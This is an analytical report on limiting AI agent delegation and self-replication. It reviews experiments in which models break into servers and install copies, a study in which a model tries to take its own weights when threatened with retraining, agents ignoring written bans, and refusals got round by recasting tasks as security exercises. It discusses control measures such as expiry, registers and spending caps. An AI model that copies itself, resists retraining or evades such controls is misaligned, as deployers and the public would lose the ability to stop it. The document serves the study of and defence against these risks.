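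Stopping agents faster requires revocation that reaches the whole tree of sub-agents. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' design, revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it, and the monitor checks all of an agent's ancestors each time the agent acts. A sub-agent that resumes after the revocation therefore has no authority. The design depends on a central table that records which agent created which. Token exchange does not guarantee the same result, since Jones and colleagues let each deployment decide whether revoking the original token affects the tokens issued from it. As a partial remedy, South points to the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets identity systems notify one another of revocations.

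Revoking the whole tree is sometimes excessive. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. If one of the invoice agent's sub-agents read a fraudulent email, the system could restrict that sub-agent and reconsider anything the invoice agent planned to do with the sub-agent's results, while the other two sub-agents carried on. If the system lacks up-to-date information about an agent's condition, it refuses that agent's request. Khan and Syed support the model with worked examples and have not tested it on running agents. The model also assumes that something else has detected the fraudulent email, which is often the hard part.

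### What can a review prove in advance?

Before the invoice agent starts, the firm might want proof that no chain of delegations could give a sub-agent permission to release payments. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this type of question in *Protection in Operating Systems*, which describes permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns.

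A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell of the access matrix where it was not before. The analysis has to leave out people who may legitimately give the right away, or it will always show a leak. The invoice firm would leave out the employee who releases payments.

Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a right will leak. The commands can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each program in the table stands for one square of the tape, and creating another program adds a square. Harrison and colleagues arrange the commands so that a particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary machine will reach that state, none can tell whether the right will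 leak. There is even a single set of commands for which no algorithm can answer correctly for every starting table.

Starting a sub-agent is creation of this kind, so the result applies to any delegation system with sufficiently flexible rules. Harrison and colleagues stress that it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe, and say that designers have to work with individual or restricted cases.

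Capping the number of agents makes the question answerable, because the table then has a finite number of possible states, but answering it can still be hard. Harrison and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete when no command can create anything. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. With three possible rights over three systems, four agents have 36 yes-or-no entries in the table, or about 69 billion possible states. With 40 agents there are 360 entries, and the number of states has 109 digits.

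If each command does only one thing, an algorithm can always decide whether a right can leak. However, such systems cannot create a sub-agent and give it a permission in the same command, and Harrison and colleagues call them unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this restricted problem is. They also found a faulty link between two versions of the safety question, but the main theorem does not depend on either the proof or the link.

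The take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder also studied in 1976, is another restricted case, and deciding whether a right can leak is far easier in it. Its rules are fixed. A program with a "take" right over another can acquire the other's rights, and a program with a "grant" right can pass its own rights on. Programs can also create new programs. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, reports that the time needed to decide whether a right can leak grows only in proportion to the size of the system. The question therefore becomes unanswerable because creation is combined with arbitrary rules about who may then receive which rights, not because of creation alone.

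In the take-grant model, rights can pass in either direction between a parent and its sub-agent, regardless of the direction of the original right, if both cooperate or an attacker has deceived both. Suppose the parent can take rights from the sub-agent but cannot grant it any. The sub-agent can create a shared folder that it controls, and the parent can take the right to put things in it and leave its own credential there for the sub-agent to collect. A reviewer should therefore treat agents that can exchange credentials in any way as though each held everything the group holds.

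Under strict attenuation, no sub-agent can hold a permission that the invoice agent lacks. The invoice agent may not release payments, so none of its sub-agents can, however many there are. The firm's reviewer only has to read the invoice agent's permissions. This guarantee fails if an agent can obtain authority in some other way, such as by finding a stray token, as the PocketOS agent did, or by changing the firm's access rules.

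*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) proposes that, on platforms where companies exchange data under contract, an agent may draft a rule but only a person may put it into force. If agents cannot change the permissions on record, it is possible to determine what they could ever obtain. But an agent can still influence the person who approves its drafts. Lee and Lee tested 90 changes to a sample agreement, six of which only relabelled how sensitive a piece of data was. All six changed what the agreement permitted, but an automatic comparison of the old and new rules passed them because the wording of the rules was the same. Advance review therefore has to cover the labels as well as the rules that refer to them.

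### Who may allow further delegation?

Attenuation limits how much authority an agent may pass on, but does not determine whether it should pass on any. With Macaroons and Biscuits, the token's holder normally decides. The practical argument for this is that only the agent doing the work knows how it will divide the task, and that it can create a sub-agent without waiting for anyone.

Lee and Lee argue that the data's owner should also help decide what sub-agents may do with it. A company that signs a contract with another may later find that a program three delegations away is handling its data. In their example, an agent clearing goods through customs may read public trade facts and commercial quantities from a certificate of origin. The data's owner declares that any sub-agent may read only the public facts, for the same purpose, and may not delegate further. This rule allows a sub-agent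 that checks the product code but blocks one that looks up the risk of dealing with the buyer, because that task requires the buyer's identity.

The owner sets only an outer limit on fields, actions, purpose and depth, and the holder divides the work as it likes within that limit. Lee and Lee use this to answer the usual objection, that an owner cannot know how somebody else's agents will organise their work. Three drawbacks are more serious. Every action needs a decision from the policy server, so work stops if the server does. Cutting off one sub-agent means amending the contract, whereas a holder-controlled system can cancel a single branch. The owner's limit also does not stop a parent from including what it has read in a sub-agent's instructions. Lee and Lee have designed this part of their system but not tested it.

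The dispute barely arises for the invoice agent while the agent, its sub-agents and the ledger all belong to one firm. It would arise if a sub-agent ran on an outside translation service and needed to read a supplier's correspondence. The supplier has an interest in where its letters go, and the firm's rules may not reflect that interest. An owner's limit seems worth its drawbacks in that case, at least for sensitive data.

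By default, common law forbids a human agent to delegate its authority without the principal's consent (*delegatus non potest delegare*). The consent may be implied, for example by the custom of a trade, and the rule matters most when the principal relied on the agent's own judgement. Contract law takes nearly the opposite position and usually lets a party have somebody else perform its duties unless the work is personal. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) base their model of software delegation on contract law and let an agent pass part of its authority to another agent, under conditions such as "only inside the corporate network". A model based on agency law would forbid further delegation until somebody allowed it.

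The legal rule applies to people and companies, because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot give or break a promise. If a bookkeeping company ran the invoice agent for a client, it would need the client's consent before giving the work to another company's agent. A valid token would not prove that the client had agreed. More generally, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that a system technically authorised an agent, but not whether anyone validly granted it the legal authority to act.

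Software can still follow the agency rule by default. A depth of zero forbids further delegation, and the "may_act" field can name the one party permitted to take over. The bookkeeper could start every agent at depth zero, raise the depth to one only when the client's contract allowed sub-agents, and record the clause that gave consent.

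## Can AI systems copy themselves without permission?

Limits on delegation apply to the sub-agents that a firm's own software starts, but they would not stop a copy that an agent set up on someone else's machine with its own model to run it. Reports of experiments on self-replication often merge three questions: whether a system can copy itself when told to (ability), whether it does so unprompted while pursuing another goal (tendency), and whether the copy could keep running and spread outside a test (survival). The answers can differ, since a model that copies itself when asked may never do so unprompted, and a copy that runs well in a laboratory may be shut down within a day by an alert network administrator.

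### Early tests of ability

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models had copied themselves without human help. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine. BGR stressed that the models were following instructions. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an online critique, found statistical gaps and described the task as little more than copying and running files from a command line. It still accepted that the researchers had plausibly proved the ability, though a trivial one.

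*RepliBench*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, setting up a copy on new hardware, and persisting there. It had 86 tasks in 20 families. The five leading models tested posed no credible threat at the time, though they could do many of the component tasks. In the best-known result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, but it had ten tries at each task. With ten independent tries, an agent that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would also score above 50 per cent.

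Both studies are now out of date. The Fudan models already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, and *RepliBench* scored each step of self-copying separately. In 2026, researchers tested the steps together and required the agent to break into the other machine itself.

### Breaking in and copying

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research gave agents a single prompt to break into a named server and install a complete copy of a model and its harness there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers tested Claude and GPT models along with several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

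| Model | Runs refused | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
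| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

The most widely reported score was Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent, but only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. Their scores therefore measure skill at setting up a model on a captured server.

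The agents usually had more trouble copying themselves than breaking into the server. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and got a working copy in two. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 64 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but most of those runs failed when it handed the copying to a sub-agent, which located the model files in only 26 per cent. Air and colleagues attribute most of these later failures to transfers that timed out and to agents running out of room for text in their working memory. Better harnesses could fix both problems.

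They also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts at the first server, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. These figures again exclude refusals. With one attempt at each server, it would get through all three about once in a thousand tries. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involved after the opening prompt. One successful chain shows that this can happen, but not how often.

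### Copying onto cheap devices

Qwen3.5-122B needs two expensive data-centre graphics processors and about 119 gigabytes of storage for its weights, which few internet-facing servers have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman investigated whether models could copy themselves using much less powerful hardware. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

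In one experiment, a 26-billion-parameter model ran split across 15 Android TV boxes. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the boxes cost about $55 each, or some $825 in all, and that the model produced 0.39 word fragments a second. At that rate, a reply of 500 fragments takes 21 minutes. If setting up a new copy took 50,000 fragments of reasoning and commands, the model would need about a day and a half, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a population of such copies would take days to double.

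In another experiment, they tested whether models could spread across eight simulated Android devices. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other open-weight model tested did so. The researchers had removed the security on the devices' control connection, so they describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* notes that one model was coordinating the spread of a different one. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) argue that the tests do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

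That objection is right about this experiment. The model that could do the whole job was too big for the TV boxes, and none of the models small enough for cheap hardware could do it. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Even so, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that when each generation of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier ones, the success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation.

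Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. If the forecast is correct, cheap devices will be able to run models capable of replication. However, the test was run without security protections, and a replicator would still have to get into devices that have some.

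### Copying unprompted

All these agents copied models because someone told them to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested what agents do when nobody mentions copying. They put each agent in charge of its own service on a realistic server cluster. In one task, the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose and fell. Two more instances of the agent were enough to handle the overload, so the researchers measured how often an agent started more than two.

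Each model had ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 instances in total and never exceeded the number the task required. Qwen2.5 72B started 66 and exceeded the required number in every trial. OpenAI's o4-mini exceeded it in six trials. GPT-4o exceeded it in only one, but it started 38 instances in total, so about 20 must have come from that trial. An average would not show this kind of failure, which is the most likely to bring down a cluster.

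The study also included a task in which the agent's service was at risk of being shut down. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 21 models showed a strong tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure.

"Self-replication" is a strong word for what happened in the load test, because the agents used the cluster's ordinary scaling command on machines that the deployer controlled and had made available to them. In the invoice firm, the equivalent would be an agent that starts nine sub-agents when two would do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the excess may come from uncertainty about whether the task is finished. The Qwen3 models overshot less often when they reasoned before acting, although the difference was only two trials in ten. The load test is good evidence that agents misjudge how many copies they need, but it only weakly supports the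 idea that they copy themselves to survive.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from the same laboratory, comes closer to testing survival as a motive. It covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and adds a scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination. In that scenario, a copy could help the agent survive as well as make the service faster.

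Other experiments have provoked models into trying to take their own weights. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as models' measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The present evidence therefore suggests that particular situations bring out the tendency. Deployers cannot easily rule out those situations, because an agent may come across a message about its own replacement during ordinary work.

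### Would a copy survive and spread?

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were unusually weak. Each server ran a purpose-built web application with one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally add, such as intrusion detection. The application also held login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. The prompt named the server to attack, so the agent never had to find one.

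Air and colleagues reply that flaws of these types turn up regularly in real software, that models' hacking skills are advancing anyway, and that the paper's main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in. They also point to Claude's improvement from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. This is a fair defence of the finding that agents can copy themselves, but a weaker defence of any claim that the copies would survive, because nobody tested how the agents would cope with a defender. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, poorly protected and equipped with the right processors.

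A low success rate would not by itself prevent spread, because a copy can keep trying. At 6 per cent per attempt, it would need about 16 attempts on average to produce one successor. If each attempt took 30 to 60 minutes, the range Air and colleagues give for a replication, this would take 8 to 16 hours, compared with the median of ten days they cite for companies to detect an intruder. However, this estimate assumes a supply of suitable targets, and each failed attempt risks detection.

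Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* discusses a laboratory worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. The worm used a small open model to plan its attacks and ran 15 times for seven days each. Its attacks succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time, but modern security software could have detected the failed attacks. In a design described by CleverHans Lab, machines too weak to run a model send their queries to a stronger machine that the worm has already captured. Only some of the machines then need to be able to run a model, which makes an ordinary office network a more plausible host.

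Household devices are more numerous and less well defended. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices controlled by ordinary malware, infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, two million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies. A single copy could reach that number in 17 doublings, which would take about seven weeks if each doubling took three days.

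Removing infections counteracts this growth. When internet providers quarantined customers infected by Mirai, an earlier network of the same kind, they cleared 92 per cent of infections in 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers nobody notified. If removal is steady, the 92 per cent figure means that infections halve about every 3.8 days. A replicator that doubles every three days would still grow under those conditions, but one that doubles every week would shrink. Zhou and Freeman's phrase "a doubling time of days" covers both cases, so the quality of the clean-up could determine whether a replicator spreads.

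Specialists interpreted the October results differently. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried that a worm might improvise ways into devices and that there might be no single place to shut it down. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said it was reasonable to consider the possibility of such spread after recent revelations about rogue AI activity, which include four incidents that Anthropic found in its own cyber tests. She cautioned that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

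Martin's criticism convincingly describes what Anthropic demonstrated. Wright (2026), in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'*, likewise notes that the company did not build a fully autonomous replicator. But it is hard to dismiss the danger by arguing that real devices are better protected than test ones, since the size of Kimwolf indicates that millions of them are not.

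Criminals may also release such a system deliberately. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using AI agents than about AI getting out of control on its own. When GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts to suppose that the ability to build AI-enabled worms became widely available, their median estimate of the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, though the sample was small and the uncertainty high. The limits a firm sets on its own agent do not address this threat, because criminals decide what limits to put on theirs.

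### Copies without weights

Some agents may be able to copy themselves without copying a model. *Personality self-replicators* observes that OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, defines each agent in text files of about 50 kilobytes. The weights of the model Qwen3.5-122B are more than two million times as large. An agent could send its text files to another computer and have the copy use a model that a company offers online.

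Such a copy is not full self-replication, because it depends on the model provider, which can cut it off. But it would carry the agent's instructions and notes, and perhaps its credentials, and it avoids the step at which most of Air and colleagues' agents failed. A safeguard based on detecting huge file transfers would not catch it. The files that define the invoice firm's agent therefore deserve protection too.

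### What a written ban is worth

The invoice agent may not copy itself. If that rule were only a sentence in its instructions, whether it worked would depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar rule by adding a ban on consuming cluster resources to the load-balancing task, a ban that any new instance would break. In another version, they added a threat of shutdown.

| Model | Copied itself, standard task | With the written ban | With the shutdown threat |
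|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One of the two Claude models obeyed the ban in every trial, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, never did. Sonnet 4 had shown notable restraint in the standard task, and under the ban it still started only the two instances it needed per trial. It apparently put the task ahead of the ban. The instructions conflicted, because the agent could not restore the service without using resources, and a clearer ban might have worked better. But real instructions also conflict, usually by accident. The earlier model's perfect score calls for caution too, because ten trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26 per cent.

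Trained refusals are no more reliable. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs against Air and colleagues' first server, none against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Presenting the task as a security exercise could get round the refusals, and because they were inconsistent, asking again might too. Anyone who has an open model's weights can also train the refusals away. Liu and colleagues similarly concluded that written reminders gave only superficial protection when agents drifted into unsafe habits as they built up their own memory and tools.

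A written ban is still worth including because it cut o4-mini's copying by more than three-quarters and shows investigators what the deployer intended. But the firm needs something outside the model to enforce it. A quota on the cluster would have prevented every excess instance in the load test. Similarly, the harness should enforce the invoice agent's cap of three sub-agents by blocking a fourth.

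Guarding the weights is an obvious way to stop an agent from copying itself to other hardware, but it is not enough. If an outside company hosts the invoice agent's model, the agent already cannot read the weights. If the firm runs an open model on its own server, it can keep the file out of the sandbox, but in some of Air and colleagues' runs the agent downloaded the same weights from a public website without anyone suggesting it. The firm would do better to deny the agent the other things a copy needs. The network allowlist blocks both the download and the connection to a new machine, and the agent should hold no credential that can rent a server or open an account with a model provider.

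## Who may permit an agent to copy itself, and how could a rule be enforced?

The invoice firm forbids its agent to copy itself and enforces the ban by withholding the network access and credentials a copy would need. These measures are enough for one agent. Rules for many agents take three forms. A ban forbids all copying. Under a capability threshold, a model's developer commits to adding safeguards once the model can replicate. A replication right gives an agent advance permission to create copies, with conditions on how many it makes, where they run and how long they last.

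### Red lines

The best-known bans appear in international statements about "red lines", meaning things no AI system should do whatever the benefit. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 and gave unauthorised self-replication as an example.

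A complete ban would be easy to apply, since any copy would break it. The Beijing wording instead allows approved copying, but does not specify who may approve it or whether one approval can cover many copies. The word "assists" suggests that a person must take part each time, which would rule out a standing permission.

The Beijing line also covers what systems can do, even if they never do it. In experiments in 2026, some open-weight models broke into a server and installed working copies of themselves when told to, so on a strict reading they have already crossed the line. Neither statement makes anyone responsible for enforcement.

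### Thresholds in company frameworks

A threshold in a developer's safety framework commits the developer to act when tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. It does not permit or forbid an agent to copy itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds that covered self-replication but have since demoted or removed them.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
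|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: the ability triggers stronger safeguards | October 2024: it triggers only more testing and preparation. July 2026: it is not among the thresholds |
| OpenAI | 2023: part of "model autonomy", a risk the company tracks | April 2025: a subject for research, with no safeguards attached |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: a critical level for AI that can run copies of itself on hardware it rents | February 2025: removed. September 2025: still absent |

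Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log why the company stopped using replication as a trigger. Replication was a provisional trigger while Anthropic worked out which threats mattered most, but by October 2024 the company had concluded that the levels of ability it first had in mind did not call for its next tier of safeguards. The current version has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A replicating agent might meet the sabotage threshold, but only if people also relied on it heavily and it had that kind of access.

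OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI studies this risk and develops tests for it, but the framework does not require safeguards after a bad test result. The only response it lists is to move replication into the tracked risks, which have thresholds. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked, including that tests can measure it.

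The definition excludes replication that depends on abilities OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking. An agent that broke into servers to copy itself would therefore be subject to safeguards as a cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) places Astra at the highest cybersecurity level, the first model to reach it. But an agent that rented servers with money from fraud might not meet any threshold.

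In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that defending only against dangers someone can describe in detail is doomed to fail, particularly for replication. OpenAI could reply that a threshold is of little use if nobody can measure it. That reply was stronger in April 2025 than it is now, because researchers have since measured replication from start to finish.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The highest of its three tiers for loss of control includes a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. That comes close to replication, but OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was also rewriting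 its main framework, as its models neared or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023.

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of relaxing their rules in "near-perfect lockstep" with the rise in ability. The companies' documents confirm that they relaxed the rules, but not that the changes tracked the results. Anthropic downgraded replication as a risk in October 2024 and OpenAI did so in April 2025, both before the release of Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6 per cent. The site's timeline puts May 2025 above late 2024, which makes Anthropic's change look later than it was. Only Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its rules falls within the year in question, and Anthropic had stopped using replication as a trigger for safeguards 16 months earlier.

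The practical loss is also smaller than the site implies, at least at Anthropic, which now commits to maintaining that next tier of safeguards because of the risk from weapons. Still, none of these documents requires its company to add safeguards because of a replication test alone.

### A conditional right

The most detailed proposal for a replication right is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues set out in November 2026. Every agent would have an entry in an independent register, linked to a person or company legally responsible for it. A software checkpoint called the legal interlock would compare each proposed act with machine-readable legal documents, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to the person responsible.

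The person or company that deploys an agent has the power to permit it to copy itself, since the agent has no legal standing. Legislation could set minimum requirements for each class of agent, and the deployer would add its own replication policy. Blycha and colleagues want the deployer to decide in advance because agents can copy themselves too quickly for anyone to consider each copy.

Suppose the invoice firm relaxes its ban so that the agent can start a second full instance when work piles up at the end of the month. A policy covering AULA's conditions might look like this:

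| Condition | The invoice firm's rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Clearing the month-end backlog |
| Number | One copy at a time and two a month |
| Depth | A copy may not make copies |
| Models and hosts | The same model, on the firm's own server |
| Inherited limits | The same access rules, and a share of the original's budget for drafts |
| Expiry | 17:00 the same day |
| Further approval | The finance manager, for each copy |
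| Registration | Before the copy does anything |

When the agent asks to copy itself, the interlock checks the request against every line of the policy. If the request passes, the register adds an entry that links the copy to the agent that made it and to the firm. The copy receives its credential with that entry. The interlock blocks requests from any copy without a credential, so the agent cannot work through a secret copy. Banks, airlines and other organisations that use the system also refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Once the backlog is clear, the firm retires the copy.

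The system is also meant to react before an agent breaks a rule. If the agent starts copying unexpectedly or opens new outgoing connections, the interlock narrows its permissions. The firm's legal documents can make the firm liable for copies made outside the policy, and can require its agents to report any unregistered agent they meet.

Copies can overload the people who supervise them. If each copy refers two doubtful cases an hour to the finance manager, ten copies refer 20. AULA therefore limits the total referrals from a family of agents and suspends further copying when the total exceeds the limit. An agent also cannot approve a request from a copy it made, because the group would then be checking itself.

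Blycha and colleagues use "replicant" for both exact copies and sub-agents with different jobs. This broad definition makes the line on models and hosts especially important, because the firm can switch off a copy on its own server. It also adds to the work of registration. If the invoice agent started 144 short-lived sub-agents in a day, each would need its own entry.

The case for AULA rests partly on using several safeguards at once. If three independent checks each miss one unlawful act in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit shrinks when the checks tend to fail together. Identical agents can also fail together, since a hidden instruction that deceives one will probably deceive its copies.

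AULA's designers also acknowledge that it cannot stop a person or an agent from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside the system. It can only reduce what such a copy obtains from the people and companies inside. The design is untested, but they plan to compare combinations of controls in simulations.

### How lifespan and copying combine

An expiry time can stop a family of copies from growing, even if each member may make more. Suppose each agent makes copies at an average rate λ and lives for a time T. It then leaves λT copies on average. If λT is below one, each generation is on average smaller than the last and the line dies out. The average number of agents that ever exist, including the original, is:

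total = 1 + λT + (λT)² + … = 1 / (1 − λT)

With one copy every 20 hours, the results are:

| Life of each agent | Copies each one leaves, on average | Agents in total, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.2 | No limit |
| 12 hours | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 8 hours | 0.4 | 1.7 |

If agents copy themselves at random moments and live for 24 hours, about 69 per cent of lines die out by chance, usually early on, and the other 31 per cent keep growing. If they live for 12 hours, every line dies out, though about 3 per cent produce more than ten agents first.

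The longest safe lifespan is 1/λ, so it shrinks as agents get better at copying themselves. Suppose an agent runs for eight hours and tries to copy itself once an hour. If it succeeds 6 per cent of the time, as Claude Opus 4 did in the break-in tests, it makes 0.48 copies on average. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 81 per cent, it makes about 6.5, and the line would die out only if each agent ran for less than about 74 minutes. These figures are rough because the tests used easy targets, but a lifespan short enough for one model could be far too long for its successor.

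In the calculation, each copy starts with a new lifespan. The rule for sub-agents is stricter because a child cannot outlast its parent. If copies inherit the original's deadline, they all stop by then, however fast they have multiplied. But if each agent makes 0.81 copies an hour, one agent becomes about 650 on average over eight hours, so an inherited deadline still needs a cap on the number of copies.

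Neither version works if some copies are not bound by the expiry rule. A file of model weights contains no clock, and an expired credential does not stop a process on a machine outside the firm's control. For a copy that never expires, T has no limit, and so neither does λT. With a 12-hour life, each line produces 1.5 copies on average, so if one copy in 100 lacks an expiry time, 100 lines will on average produce one or two agents that never have to stop. An agent that sets up its own copy could leave the rule out, so the clock has to be in something the agent cannot change, such as the server it runs on.

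### Who can enforce a rule?

Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The deployer has less control in each successive case.

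They advise a deployer to work out which of these settings its system belongs to, find the controls that suit the risks there, decide whether to deploy at all and with which controls, keep governing the system afterwards, and recognise the limits of its own control. The invoice firm can enforce a rule against copying only on its own servers, accounts and credentials, and it depends on others to enforce the rule elsewhere.

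| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the weights | Keep the weights private and cut off agents that use its hosted model | Recall weights it has published |
| Cloud and payment providers | Refuse an account, close it or limit spending | Switch off a hijacked machine elsewhere |
| Counterparties | Refuse to deal with an unregistered copy | Stop a copy that needs nothing from them |
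| States | Require registration, assign liability and order a shutdown | Enforce an order when nobody controls the copies |

The holder of a private model is in the best position to enforce a rule on copying, because a copied agent needs access to either the model's weights or its hosted service. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes keeping models in sandboxes during research and monitoring them closely when the company uses them internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this kind of control.

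Cloud and payment providers can control copies that run on rented machines. Blycha and colleagues point out that a copy needs computing power, money and data, which a registered agent obtains through transactions with a spending ceiling. If a server costs €2 an hour, a ceiling of €50 pays for one copy for 25 hours or 25 copies for one hour. Once the ceiling is reached, the provider switches the servers off, whether or not the copies have an expiry rule. But the ceiling doesn't limit an agent that has broken into somebody else's server or a network of television boxes, because it doesn't pay to run there.

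Refusal by counterparties works best against copies that need to open accounts, make purchases or claim benefits. It does little against a copy that needs only processors and an internet connection, for example to attack other machines. Its effectiveness also depends on how many organisations take part, since a copy that one supplier turns away can try another, but the organisations that refuse are still protected.

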